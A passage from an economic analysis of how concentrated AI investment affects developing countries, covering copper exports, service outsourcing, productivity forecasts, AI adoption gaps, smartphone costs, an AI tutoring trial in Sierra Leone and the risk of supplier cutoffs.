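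Metals are the clearest link between the poorest countries and AI. Data centres need copper for cables, transformers and cooling equipment, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) and Zambia, both least developed countries, mine a lot of it. Chile, which is much richer, does too. The January report has no estimate of what any of the three earns from AI. The DRC is also by far the largest producer of cobalt, but most cobalt goes into batteries, so demand for it depends much more on electric cars than on data centres.

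A rough calculation suggests that AI uses only a small part of the world's copper. If data centres contain 30 tonnes of copper per megawatt of capacity, the 29.6 gigawatts of AI data centres that Stanford HAI counts would hold about 890,000 tonnes. Builders installed that copper over several years, while the world's mines produce about 23 million tonnes every year. At $10,000 a tonne, the copper would have cost $8.9 billion, about 1% of what the United States now spends on data centres and their equipment in a year.

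AI could still help copper exporters by raising the price of all the copper they sell, because new mines take many years to open. If the price rose by 5%, or $500 a tonne, because of AI, Chile's mines would take in about $2.7 billion more a year at their 2024 output of roughly 5.3 million tonnes, or about $135 per resident. The Congo's mines, which produced 3.3 million tonnes, would take in $1.7 billion more, or $15 per resident, and Zambia's would take in about $350 million more, or $16 per resident.

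The 5% is only an illustration, and AI's real effect on the price could be much smaller. Residents would also receive less than these amounts. Foreign companies own most of the Congo's large copper mines, so its people gain mainly through taxes, royalties and wages, whereas Chile has a large state-owned copper company. All three countries import most of their refined fuel, and higher oil prices may well have cost them more than AI has brought in.

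Developing countries gain very unevenly from selling to the AI industry. Malaysia, Thailand and Viet Nam, with about 200 million people between them, have a direct share in this fast-growing trade, while the least developed countries, with more than a billion people, have almost no part in it outside mining. *Global trade growth in 2026*, an article by three World Bank economists, similarly finds that a handful of economies have captured most of the export gains from AI.

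### Will AI replace service exports?

Some developing countries earn money by answering phones and processing documents for foreign companies, and AI could take over part of this work. Suppose an American bank pays a call centre in Manila $20 million a year and replaces it with an American AI service that costs $5 million. The Philippines loses $20 million of exports, while in the United States the bank saves $15 million and the AI company collects the other $5 million.

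Richer countries may lose call-centre jobs to AI before poorer ones do. Wages are lower in the Philippines, so a US company saves more by replacing a worker in Ohio than one in Manila, and it may cut jobs at home while still sending work abroad. Philippine call-centre employment could then keep rising for a while and fall later, as AI services become cheaper.

冯 reported that world exports of computer services grew by 18% in the first quarter of 2026 and 12% in the second, from a year earlier. The IMF credits India's growth partly to strong services. But world exports of computer services could keep growing even if call centres in poorer countries lost business, because these services consist largely of software and cloud computing, and the United States is the largest exporter of AI-related services.

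Employment figures could miss part of the loss too, because call centres can keep their staff while cutting hours or accepting lower prices from foreign clients. Data on export revenue and wages would show sooner whether AI is reducing what these countries earn.

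## Does concentrated investment widen the gap between rich and poor countries?

Concentrated AI investment could widen the gap, but so far it has probably had very little effect on how fast poorer countries catch up. Its future effect depends mainly on how much AI raises productivity and which countries' workers can use it.

### How the gap could widen

Companies in the countries that develop AI may learn to use it sooner because they are close to the engineers who build it. Productivity and incomes in those countries would then rise faster. This effect depends on the benefits of AI staying near where it is developed, which is far from certain. A law firm in Nairobi can subscribe to an American AI model for about the same price as one in San Francisco. How much it gains depends on how well it uses the model, wherever the data centre is.

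Poorer countries have very little computing capacity of their own. In mid-2025, emerging and developing economies had less than a quarter of the world's data-centre capacity, and low-income countries had less than 0.1%, according to the World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026). But firms can rent computing power from abroad, so this shortage hurts them less than a shortage of roads or electricity.

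Poorer countries may also pay a lot for AI that others own. Suppose a Kenyan bank pays an American company $100 for an AI service that saves it $300. Kenya is $200 better off, and the American company keeps what remains of the $100 after costs. If the company had no competitors, it could charge $290 and take nearly all the gain. Profits therefore widen the gap a lot only if a few companies can keep prices close to what AI is worth to its users. Cheap or freely available Chinese models make that harder.

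AI could also draw capital away from poorer countries. Foreign investment figures show little sign of this so far, but AI companies could still push up interest rates around the world if their borrowing is large compared with the world's savings. A government that owes 60% of GDP would eventually pay an extra 0.3% of GDP a year in interest if its rate rose by half a percentage point.

AI could make low wages less of an advantage. Suppose the labour to sew a jacket costs $20 in Ohio and $3 in Bangladesh, and shipping from Bangladesh adds $2. If a machine could sew the jacket anywhere for $4, the Ohio factory would become a dollar cheaper than the Bangladeshi one. Bangladesh would lose the kind of work that helped South Korea and China to industrialise. But automating this work requires cheap robots that can handle soft cloth, which better software alone will not provide.

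If productivity or profits rise faster in rich countries, a poor country falls further behind without becoming poorer. Losing investment or export work would be more harmful because it could reduce the country's income.

### Convergence was slowing before the boom

In its mid-year update, UN DESA puts labour productivity in developing economies at about a quarter of the level in developed ones, adjusted for price differences, and much lower still in low-income countries. The gap has narrowed only modestly in twenty years, mostly because of Asia. In East and South Asia, productivity grew by close to 6% a year before the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and has grown more slowly since. Productivity growth has dropped to about 1% a year in Africa and nearly stopped in Latin America, while in Western Asia productivity has been falling.

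The slowdown in convergence that UN DESA reported for 2022–2025 therefore had a long history. The World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* (2026) warns that developing economies other than China and India are on course to lose nearly a decade of convergence because of a series of shocks since 2019. Fortune (2026), citing the same publication, reported that nearly half of all developing economies have failed to narrow the gap since 2019.

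Several causes of the gap have nothing to do with AI. The pandemic and two surges in energy prices hit countries that had little money to limit the damage. The World Bank's *Navigating a Cloudy Outlook* (2026) links rising debt since 2010 to an increase of about 1.1 percentage points in the extra interest that developing countries pay compared with safer borrowers. UN DESA finds that private investment has barely grown in Africa and Latin America since 2000, while in East Asia it has grown more than sixfold.

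Education is another long-standing problem. UN DESA finds that years of schooling, adjusted for how much people learn, were roughly the same in sub-Saharan Africa in 2015 as in East Asia in 1970. Partly for such reasons, the growth rate that developing economies can sustain without raising inflation was already falling. The World Bank estimates it at 5.9% a year in 2000–2009 and expects 4.1% in 2020–2029.

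Economists can't observe how fast poorer countries would have caught up without AI, so they can't directly measure its effect on convergence. But estimates of AI's effect on rich countries suggest that the effect on convergence is tiny. Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, put AI's contribution to US productivity growth in 2025 at 0.01 percentage points. Furman's estimate for the American investment and share-price boom is larger, at 0.6% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026, but even that would only lower a poorer country's income from 25% to 24.9% of the American level.

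The latest growth figures don't fit the warning well either. According to UN DESA's mid-year figures, developing economies grew 2.5 percentage points faster than developed ones in 2024 and 2.9 points faster in 2025, when private AI investment more than doubled. The World Bank found that growth in low-income countries rose from 3.7% to 5.0%. These figures are for total output, and poorer countries' populations grow faster, so the figures overstate how fast those countries are catching up per person.

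This does not show that AI investment helped poorer countries in 2025. UN DESA expects developing economies' lead to shrink to 2.4 points in 2026, mainly because of the war in the Middle East.

### How much could AI raise productivity?

UN DESA's two sources for AI's effect on productivity, Acemoglu and Arnon, use nearly the same method. Both estimate the share of the economy's work that AI will affect and multiply it by the average cost saving.

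Acemoglu estimates that AI could do most of the work in tasks that account for 20% of wages, and that using it will be profitable in 23% of those tasks, or 4.6% of the economy. He assumes that AI cuts labour costs in these tasks by 27%. Since labour makes up a little over half of total costs, those fall by about 15%. Multiplying 4.6% by 15% gives a productivity gain of 0.7% over ten years.

Arnon, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania's Penn Wharton Budget Model, estimates that AI could affect 40% of work. This is higher than Acemoglu's estimate, mainly because Arnon includes tasks in which AI could do between 50% and 90% of the work. He also expects the savings to grow as AI improves. He bases his estimate of how quickly firms will adopt AI on how quickly they adopted personal computers, the internet and cloud computing. He forecasts a gain of 1.5% by 2035 and nearly 3% by 2055.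 AI adds most to growth in the early 2030s in his forecast, about 0.2 percentage points a year, and less once most firms that can use it are doing so.

Other economists have put much higher numbers into the same formula. *The Global Impact of AI*, a 2025 IMF working paper by Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, compares Acemoglu's estimate with one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who found a median gain of 6.8% over ten years.

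| | Acemoglu | Arnon | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work that AI could affect | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Part of that work where using AI pays | 23% | 23% | 50% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 25%, rising to 40% | 40% |
| Productivity gain over about ten years | 0.7% | 1.5% | 6.8% |

The 23% is the weakest number in the two lower estimates. It comes from Svanberg and colleagues' study of computer vision, software that interprets images. At the time, a company that wanted such software often had to pay for a system built specially for one task. A language model can do thousands of different tasks without being rebuilt, so it should be cost-effective for a larger share of them. Replacing 23% with 50%, and changing nothing else, would raise Arnon's estimate from 1.5% to about 3.3%.

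The estimated savings are also out of date. Arnon averages results from trials of tools such as ChatGPT-3.5 and GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, and AI has improved enormously since then. He also leaves out any effect on innovation. If AI speeds up research, it could raise productivity year after year, but his formula includes only a one-time gain.

The estimates could be too high, however. Researchers tend to run trials on tasks that suit AI, and the firms that adopt it first are often those with the most to gain. The World Bank notes that fewer than a fifth of American firms use AI, so the results may not hold for the rest. Saving time on one task also does little for a company if the work then waits for approval.

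Newer forecasts still disagree. In February 2026 the US Congressional Budget Office expected AI to add 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, according to Third Way, an American think tank. That adds up to about 1%, which is between Acemoglu's estimate and Arnon's. In June the World Bank found estimates ranging from 0.07 to about 1 percentage point a year and used 0.6 as the midpoint. This midpoint summarizes published estimates and is not necessarily the most likely outcome, but it is four times Arnon's average of about 0.15 points a year.

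The World Bank, citing Aghion and Bunel, reports that computers and communications technology added about 0.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and that electricity may have added 0.9 points in Europe. If AI does as much as computers did, it will raise productivity by about 5% in a decade. UN DESA's sources therefore expect AI to have a much smaller effect than the personal computer and the internet. Their forecasts look too low for a technology that can already write software and carry out research, although firms may be slow to reorganise around AI, as factories were with electricity, which took them decades.

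### What this would do to the gap

Suppose productivity is 100 in rich countries and 25 in poor ones. If AI raises productivity by 1.5% in rich countries and does nothing for poor ones, the poor countries fall from 25% of the rich level to 24.6%. A 30% gain in rich countries would lower that share to 19.2%.

The 30% figure matches the World Bank's most optimistic scenario, in which world productivity grows by 2.7% a year from 2026 to 2039 rather than 0.8%. The difference compounds to about 30% over those 14 years. The Bank's scenario assumes that all countries gain equally, so the gap stays the same. The table below shows what happens if poor countries gain nothing, or half as much as rich ones.

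| Gain in rich countries | Where the figure comes from | Poor countries' level if they gain nothing | If they gain half as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | Acemoglu | 24.8% | 24.9% |
| 1.5% | Arnon | 24.6% | 24.8% |
| 6.8% | Aghion and Bunel | 23.4% | 24.2% |
| 8.7% | World Bank midpoint, to 2039 | 23.0% | 24.0% |
| 30% | World Bank's top scenario, to 2039 | 19.2% | 22.1% |

If productivity in a poor country normally grows two percentage points a year faster than in rich countries, a 1.5% gain for the rich countries alone sets the poor country back by about nine months. A 30% gain sets it back by about 13 years, which would cancel nearly all of its catching up between 2026 and 2039. In much of Africa and Latin America, productivity has been growing too slowly to catch up at all, so even a small setback would be hard to reverse.

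A 30% gain would require far more from AI than any task-based estimate allows. To produce 30% more with the same workers and equipment, an economy has to cut the cost of what it already makes by about 23%. Arnon expects AI to affect only about 15% of GDP even after two decades, and to cut costs there by less than half. A 30% gain is therefore plausible only if AI can do much more of the economy's work than he assumes, or if it greatly speeds up innovation.

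Faster innovation might favour rich countries less than cheaper office work would. A new malaria vaccine or a better variety of maize could do more for Malawi than for Germany. But companies mostly do research for customers who can pay, and patents can keep prices high for years.

UN DESA's warning therefore makes more sense if AI's gains are several times larger than Acemoglu and Arnon expect, which may well happen.

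### What happens in models of the world economy

Cerutti and colleagues used one of the IMF's main economic models to estimate how AI would affect different groups of countries over ten years. They assumed that a country's productivity gain depends on how many of its workers have jobs that AI could affect, how well prepared the country is, and whether it has access to the technology. They measured preparedness with an IMF index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation, on which the United States scores 0.77 and the low-income group 0.35.

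In services such as health, education and retail, 67% of American workers have jobs that are highly exposed to AI, compared with 47% in low-income countries. The model multiplies each share by the preparedness score, which gives 0.52 for the United States and 0.16 for low-income countries. The model's direct productivity gain in these services is therefore about a third as large in low-income countries.

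After investment and trade have adjusted, the differences in GDP are smaller. In the scenario with high productivity growth, AI raises GDP by 5.4% in the United States, 4.4% in the European Union and Switzerland, 3.5% in China and 2.7% in low-income countries. In the low-growth scenario, each gain is about a third as large. The low-income group has only eight countries, including Bangladesh and Nigeria. Most of the world's poorest countries belong to a residual group, whose GDP rises by 2.2% in the high-growth scenario.

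The American gain is twice that of low-income countries, but since everyone gains, a country with 25% of the American income level would fall only to 24.4%. Cerutti and colleagues also ran a scenario in which export restrictions and other barriers halve the productivity gains in developing countries other than China. That lowers GDP there by about one percentage point on average, and the same country would fall to roughly 24.1%.

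These results support the UN's prediction that rich countries will gain more, but not its explanation. In the main scenarios, every country has full access to AI wherever investors put their money, and the gap still widens because countries differ in jobs and preparedness. The model also leaves out foreign ownership, so it cannot show profits flowing to American shareholders. If Cerutti and colleagues are right, spreading AI investment more evenly would not close the gap unless it also changed people's jobs and how well they can use AI.

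The result also depends heavily on the assumption that productivity gains are proportional to preparedness. The assumption is reasonable, since a hospital with frequent power cuts will get less out of AI, but it largely guarantees that rich countries gain more. When Cerutti and colleagues raised preparedness in developing countries to the level of the best performers among their peers, the gap shrank but did not disappear.

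The IMF model gives little reason to think AI will draw capital out of poorer countries. In the model, AI makes services cheaper in rich countries, their currencies weaken somewhat after adjusting for prices, and their exports rise. This more than offsets the foreign capital that AI investment attracts, so rich countries borrow less from abroad on balance. The weaker currencies would also slightly raise poorer countries' incomes measured in dollars.

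Alonso and colleagues reached a much gloomier conclusion in *Will the AI revolution cause a great divergence?* (2022). They modelled a rich and a poor country that differ only in productivity, and treated AI as robots that do the work of people. Robots save more money where wages are high, so companies install more of them in the rich country. Capital then flows there from the poor country, whose GDP falls for a time. If robots replace only unskilled workers, the loss can be permanent, because the poor country's exports fall in price.

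The two models give different results mainly because they treat workers differently. Cerutti and colleagues assume that AI makes whole industries more productive, and do not model workers being replaced. Alonso and colleagues assume that machines compete directly with workers, so a country whose main advantage is cheap labour has much more to lose. Cerutti and colleagues' model is probably the better guide for the next few years, when AI will mostly do office work, which is a small part of employment in poor countries. If robots become cheap and capable, Alonso and colleagues' model will become more relevant.

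Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz make a similar argument in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021). They argue that AI tends to reduce the need for labour and natural resources, which many poor countries sell, and that it favours markets in which one or two companies take most of the business. Developing countries could then lose much of what they have gained from trade over the past half century, and those that planned to grow by exporting manufactured goods would need another strategy. Their explanation of how this could happen does not show how likely it is.

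The World Bank found that few studies estimate AI's effect on productivity in developing economies, and that those that do generally report much lower gains there. It cites only two, one of which is the paper by Cerutti and colleagues, so the Bank's agreement with that paper adds little independent evidence.

### Could AI help poorer countries catch up?

The best argument that AI will narrow the gap is that it supplies expertise, which poor countries lack. An AI system that can read X-rays is more useful to a clinic without a radiologist than to a hospital with ten. Farmers who have never met an agronomist could photograph a diseased plant and get advice by phone. The World Bank calls such tools "small AI", because they can run on cheap devices and don't need the most advanced models.

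Latecomers also avoid much of the cost of developing a technology. If competition keeps AI cheap, American investors will have paid for most of it while people everywhere benefit. World Bank economists expect that AI, together with clean energy and closer regional trade, can eventually speed up growth in developing countries, according to Axios' *Poorest countries aren't set up to benefit from AI productivity* (2026).

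Customer-support agents in the Philippines became 15% more productive on average when they had an AI assistant, and the World Bank reports that in some occupations AI helps the least experienced workers most. Productivity gaps between countries should shrink if AI also helps the poorest countries most, but this evidence compares workers in the same job, not countries. A new agent in Manila has the same computer and customers as an experienced colleague, while a clinic in rural Chad lacks much of what a clinic in France has.

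Cerutti and colleagues expect the gap to widen, but they give M-Pesa as an example of how a poor country can leap ahead. This Kenyan service lets people send, save and borrow money by mobile phone, and it spread quickly because so many Kenyans had no bank nearby. AI could spread in the same way wherever people have phones but few doctors, teachers or lawyers. However, M-Pesa needed only a basic phone and a network of agents who handled cash. Many uses of AI need more than that, such as a clinic with the medicine to treat what the AI diagnoses.

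The mix of jobs is a bigger obstacle. About 60% of jobs in advanced economies are exposed to AI, compared with 26% in low-income countries. For low-income countries to gain as much overall, AI would have to raise productivity 2.3 times as much in each exposed job. If they also use AI less, in proportion to their preparedness scores, the multiple rises to about five. The Philippine result does not suggest gains that large, because it is below the average saving of about 25% that Arnon found across studies, most of them from rich countries.

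These exposure figures could be misleading, because researchers estimated what AI could do for existing jobs largely from descriptions of American work. A farmer in Malawi could gain much more from an AI agronomist than an American farmer who has a degree and a paid adviser. Farming employs a large share of workers in the poorest countries, so even a modest improvement in harvests could outweigh bigger gains among their few office workers. We would therefore learn more from trials that measure how AI advice affects harvests than from another study of programmers.

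Experience with earlier technologies gives less reason for optimism. New technologies now reach poor countries sooner than they used to, but UN DESA, citing research by Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, reports that the gap in how productively countries use them has kept growing. Many people in Africa and Latin America have left farming for jobs in shops, restaurants and personal services, where productivity is low. Arnon estimates that in the United States, AI could do about 10% of the work in farming and about 18% in food service and personal care. Moving from a farm to a restaurant therefore does little to increase the share of a worker's job that AI could do.

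## Can countries gain from AI that others paid to build?

Countries often benefit from technologies they did not help develop. Almost every country has eliminated polio, for example, with vaccines American scientists created. If AI spreads the same way, a country's share of AI investment is a poor guide to how much it will gain, and the UN's argument is much weaker.

So far, the case that poorer countries can use AI built elsewhere is stronger than the case that they benefit from it. About two thirds of the people who use AI live in these countries, but they are less likely than users in richer countries to have good internet access or an AI model that works well in their language, and their employers make less use of AI.

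The World Bank takes a similar view to the objectors, arguing in its *World Development Report 2026* (2026) that developing countries can benefit from AI without building large general-purpose models. The Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, said at the launch in August that AI had thrown these countries "a lifeline", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Bank Calls on Developing Countries to Embrace AI for Better Governance* (2026). But the Bank adds that importing AI tools is not enough. People must be able to get and afford them, the tools must be useful in local languages and for local tasks, and firms and governments must be able to use them.

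### Who uses AI

Microsoft publishes the broadest data on AI use. It estimates the share of people aged 15–64 who used generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) in a given period. It divides countries into a Global North and a Global South, which roughly match the UN's developed and developing economies. The table combines figures from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) with second-quarter figures reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

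| Share of working-age people using AI | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |
| United States | – | 28.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| Gap between North and South, in percentage points | 9.8 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 12.6 |
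| North divided by South | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.78 |

Microsoft concludes that the gap in AI use between the North and the South is widening. It is widening in percentage points, but the ratio has hardly changed, because use grew by 26% in the North and 24% in the South between the first half of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. UN DESA uses ratios to discuss income convergence, and by that measure poorer countries are roughly keeping pace in AI use but not catching up. If the South keeps adding users at the same speed, it will reach the North's early-2025 level in the second half of 2028, a little over three years later.

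AI use is far less concentrated than AI investment. Microsoft's averages imply that about four fifths of the world's working-age people and about two thirds of AI users live in its Global South, which must include both China and India to be that large. The United States has about 7% of the world's AI users, although its companies raised 83% of private AI investment in 2025. It ranks 21st in the share of people who use AI, far behind Singapore (64.3%) and the United Arab Emirates (more than 70%), which both have far less AI investment.

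These figures are rough, especially for poor countries. Microsoft starts from anonymised data on the use of its own products and adjusts for each country's devices, operating systems and internet access. Where few people own a Windows computer, the result depends heavily on the adjustments. Microsoft also counts everyone who used AI at all in the period, so a student who asked one question counts as much as a programmer who used it all day.

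Measures of how much people use AI show a steeper divide. Anthropic's Economic Index tracks use of the company's AI model, Claude, relative to each country's working-age population. In September 2025 it found that a country with 1% higher income per person typically had about 0.7% more use per person. At that rate, a country with a tenth of another's income per person would have about a fifth of its use per person. The index has its own bias, because Claude is especially popular with programmers and Anthropic does not offer it in China. People in poorer countries may rely more on free or Chinese alternatives.

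OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's user base is becoming more global. But the data cover only individual plans, not the accounts that companies buy for their staff, which probably matter more for productivity.

Business surveys fill part of that gap. About 23% of formal firms in India use some form of AI, compared with 43% in the United States, according to the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*. The ratio is close to Microsoft's for individuals, but the Bank finds a wider gap in advanced uses. Most Indians work in informal businesses, so formal firms are a small and unusually modern part of the economy. The American figure is more than double the "fewer than a fifth" that the Bank gave in June, presumably because the surveys define AI use differently. The comparison between the two countries is therefore more useful than either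 number alone.

Income does not fully determine how many people use AI. In its mid-year update, UN DESA notes that outcomes vary widely among countries with similar incomes, and that some middle-income economies "are already showing rapid user adoption". It cites an OECD paper by Chaar and colleagues, *AI and the global productivity divide* (2025).

Microsoft's data fit this remark. South Africa reached 23.1% in the first quarter of 2026, according to IT-Online (2026), slightly ahead of Japan, which is several times richer. Thailand, whose average income is similar to South Africa's, was at 13.4% a quarter later, according to the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026). Thailand earns much more than South Africa from exporting AI hardware, so selling equipment to the AI industry and using AI are separate ways to gain from it.

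### Electricity, internet and language

Many people in poorer countries cannot use AI because they are not online. Microsoft reports the following shares for the first quarter of 2026, though the figures on electricity, internet access and skills come from older international statistics.

| | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|
| Have electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% |
| Use the internet | 90.1% | 65.7% |
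| Have basic digital skills | 70.1% | 48.2% |
| Use AI | 27.5% | 15.4% |

Dividing AI users by internet users gives about 31% in the North and 23% in the South. If internet access in the South rose to the northern level and 23% of internet users there still used AI, the share of people using AI would rise from 15.4% to about 21%, closing nearly half the gap with the North. The true effect would probably be smaller, because people who are still offline tend to be poorer and less educated than those already connected. Microsoft also uses internet access to calculate its estimates of AI use, so the two are bound to be related.

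Conditions in the poorest regions are much worse than the averages. The World Bank reports that some 900 million people in sub-Saharan Africa, well over half of the population, are offline. A household also counts as having electricity even if the power fails every evening. Short outages matter little to someone asking a chatbot a question on a charged phone, but they are a serious problem for a company that wants AI to answer its customers all day.

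Language also affects how useful AI is. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* (2025) found lower use in countries where most people speak "low-resource" languages, which have little digital text for training models. The difference remained after Microsoft adjusted for income and internet access.

Evidence from Japan and South Korea suggests that better language support can increase AI use quickly. On one standard test of general knowledge, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored about 50% in Japanese and 70% in English. GPT-4o, a later model, narrowed that gap from 20 points to 9, and on a harder test GPT-5 did slightly better in Japanese than in English. The share of Japanese people using AI rose by 34% between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. In South Korea, use surged after OpenAI released GPT-5, which was much better in Korean than earlier models.

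Better language support was probably not the only cause, since AI improved in other ways and Japan's government was promoting it. Japanese and Korean also have vast amounts of digital text. Microsoft tracks progress with a test in 14 languages, including Swahili, Yoruba and Bengali but not Chichewa, the most widely spoken language in Malawi. Developers will have less reason to improve AI in Chichewa than in Japanese, because far fewer people speak it and most of them have little money to spend on AI.

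### The price of AI, and of a phone to use it on

Free versions make basic AI affordable to almost anyone who is already online, but not the best models or heavy use. A subscription at $20 a month costs $240 a year, which is less than 0.5% of an average income of $50,000 but 24% of an average income of $1,000. Companies can offer cheaper plans in poorer countries, and competition gives them a reason to do so.

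The phone may be harder to afford, and the AI boom is making phones more expensive. Data centres and phones both need memory chips, and AI companies are willing to pay more for them. The market research firm IDC estimates that supply agreements and AI orders now take about half of the available memory capacity, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). IDC expects the average price of a smartphone to rise by about 29% in 2026, and shipments of phones priced under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027.

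Higher memory prices raise the price of cheap phones by the largest percentage because memory makes up a larger share of what they cost. If memory accounts for $20 of a $100 phone and $60 of a $1,000 phone, doubling the price of memory makes the cheap phone 20% more expensive and the other 6% more expensive.

IDC expects total phone shipments to fall by about 14% in 2026, which is a better guide to how many purchases people will cancel or delay than the drop of two thirds in phones under $200. A $180 phone that becomes 29% more expensive costs $232, so it leaves the under-$200 category even if people keep buying it. Many people will keep an old phone for longer or buy a used one. Memory makers can build more factories, although that takes years.

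Still, competition for memory chips is one of the clearest ways AI investment in rich countries makes life harder for people in poor ones. A farmer in Uganda who was about to buy a first smartphone is competing for those chips with some of the world's richest companies. The January report does not discuss this effect. If the shortage lasts, it will delay access to AI, mobile banking and everything else people do online.

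Some AI services avoid the problem because they work by text message or voice call on a basic phone. The World Bank is optimistic about such tools, which can give a farmer a local weather forecast or help a health worker decide whom to refer to a doctor. They cannot do some things that a smartphone can, such as photograph a diseased plant.

### Does AI help the people who use it?

A trial in Sierra Leone provides good evidence that a very poor country can benefit from AI that others developed. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026) reports that mathematics scores were 0.26 standard deviations higher after eight weeks of lessons with teacher-led use of a tutor based on Gemini, Google's AI model. The researchers assigned access to the tutor at random to separate its effect from other differences between students.

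A gain of that size would move an average student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. Google DeepMind equates it to more than a year of typical progress. That figure is high partly because students in very poor countries often learn little in a normal school year, so a modest gain in test scores can equal a lot of schooling.

Sierra Leone is one of the least developed countries and has no significant AI industry, so its students gained from investment made almost entirely elsewhere. The result is also more relevant to the UN's warning than those from call-centre trials, because weak schooling is one of the main reasons productivity in Africa has lagged.

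The result warrants caution because Google was testing its own product, and eight weeks is too short to tell whether students will remember what they learned or earn more as adults. Teachers led the sessions, so the result does not show what would happen if a school without enough teachers handed out tablets. Stronger students gained most, which suggests that AI could help a country catch up while leaving its weakest students further behind.

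The World Bank claims in *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) that AI could let developing countries achieve in a decade what might otherwise take a century, provided that governments quickly improve power supplies, internet access, skills and institutions. This may be possible for a particular service, such as screening for a disease that few local doctors can diagnose, but it is very hard to believe for incomes. If income per person grows by 1.5% a year, it rises about 4.4-fold in a century. To rise that much in a decade, it would have to grow by 16% a year, which no large country has ever sustained.

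The World Bank's own estimate for jobs is more modest. The Bank finds that AI could meaningfully raise productivity in 16.2% of jobs in developing economies, according to EconoTimes' *World Bank Says Local Readiness Will Shape AI Gains in Developing Economies* (2026). About five in six workers would see little direct change in their productivity. They could still benefit as patients, parents or customers if AI improved clinics and schools, and in very poor countries those benefits may be larger than the gains at work.

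### Technologies arrive sooner, but poorer countries use them less

In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), Comin and Mestieri, whose research UN DESA cites, studied how technologies spread around the world over two centuries. They separated how long a technology took to reach a country from how intensively the country then used it. Over time, the delay in poor countries shrank relative to rich ones, but the gap in intensity of use grew. They found that this growing gap could account for the divergence in incomes during the twentieth century.

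For example, tractors have arrived in a country once the first few farmers own them, but harvests rise nationwide only when most farmers can buy or hire one, find fuel for it and get it repaired.

AI fits the first half of this pattern very well, because a new model can reach most countries within days of its release, whereas earlier technologies often took decades. The objection that everyone can use AI is therefore mostly about arrival. Microsoft's figures also mostly measure arrival, because they count anyone who has tried AI. The evidence on intensity is less encouraging. Claude use rises steeply with income, and Indian firms lag further behind American firms in advanced uses than in simple ones.

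Using AI often requires more than a subscription. A tax office could use AI to find companies that underreport their sales, but only if it has digital records and enough inspectors to follow up. UN DESA points out that earlier technologies raised productivity across whole economies only after firms also invested in skills, management and new ways of organising work. It finds that weak management and a shortage of skills still hold back adoption in many developing countries.

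AI may turn out better than this history suggests, because it can supply some of the skills needed to use it. An AI model can explain to a shopkeeper, step by step, how to set up a spreadsheet and check it for errors, while a tractor cannot teach anyone to drive or repair it. AI models also improve without the user buying a new machine. These advantages matter most for people who work alone or in small businesses. They help less in large organisations, where the obstacle is often managers who don't want to change how things are done.

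Governments in poorer countries have been slower to plan for AI, but the January report's figures on national AI strategies are from 2023 and now out of date. For example, Zambia launched a strategy in 2024 and Kenya in 2025. In 2023, 12% of least developed countries had a strategy. That is only five or six countries, so Zambia alone would raise the share by about two percentage points. A better sign of readiness would be whether a government has set aside money or staff to carry out its plan.

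### What happens if the supplier cuts off access?

A country that relies on foreign AI can lose access to it because of decisions it has no say in. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that the US government now has a licensing system in practice, even though its official framework is voluntary.

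The interruption lasted 19 days and affected two models from one company, so it probably did little lasting economic damage, and it was not aimed at poor countries. But it showed that the US government can remove a leading AI model from the market at short notice, which makes it riskier to build an important service around one. A three-week interruption would be tolerable for a bank that uses AI to draft marketing emails, but not for a health ministry that uses it to answer emergency calls.

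The World Bank sensibly recommends building systems that can switch between AI suppliers. Switching is fairly easy if an organisation uses AI for general tasks such as translation, but harder if it has spent months adapting and testing one model for medical advice. Being able to switch also helps less if a government restricts all of its country's AI companies at once, or if American and Chinese suppliers both limit access.

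In its mid-year update, UN DESA warns that broader restrictions of this kind, on trade in chips, AI and other advanced technologies, could raise costs and slow the spread of knowledge between countries. It considers low-income countries especially exposed because they rely heavily on technology from abroad. Cerutti and colleagues estimated a modest loss from such barriers, but the loss would be larger if AI turned out to be more valuable than they assumed.

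Open-weight models offer more protection. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without its developer's help. If a company publishes the weights, a university in Ghana can download them, adapt the model to a local language and keep using it even if the developer or its government later objects. The best open-weight models are Chinese and are some months behind the best American models, but that lag matters little for tasks such as tutoring or summarising documents.

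Open-weight models also help keep prices down. Any cloud company can offer them, so customers pay little more than the cost of the computing power. A closed model can cost more only if it is better or more convenient.

However, running a large model takes expensive hardware. The World Bank reports that sub-Saharan Africa has 18% of the world's people but 0.6% of its data-centre capacity, and that only 5% of those facilities are ready for AI. Most African users of a large open-weight model would therefore have to run it on rented computers abroad, and a foreign government could cut off that access too. Smaller models can run on a laptop, and some on a phone, but they are less capable.

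Companies could also stop publishing their best models, since training one is expensive and giving it away brings in no direct revenue. Users could keep the versions they had already downloaded, but these would fall further behind the newest models each year.

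## How could AI widen inequality within countries?

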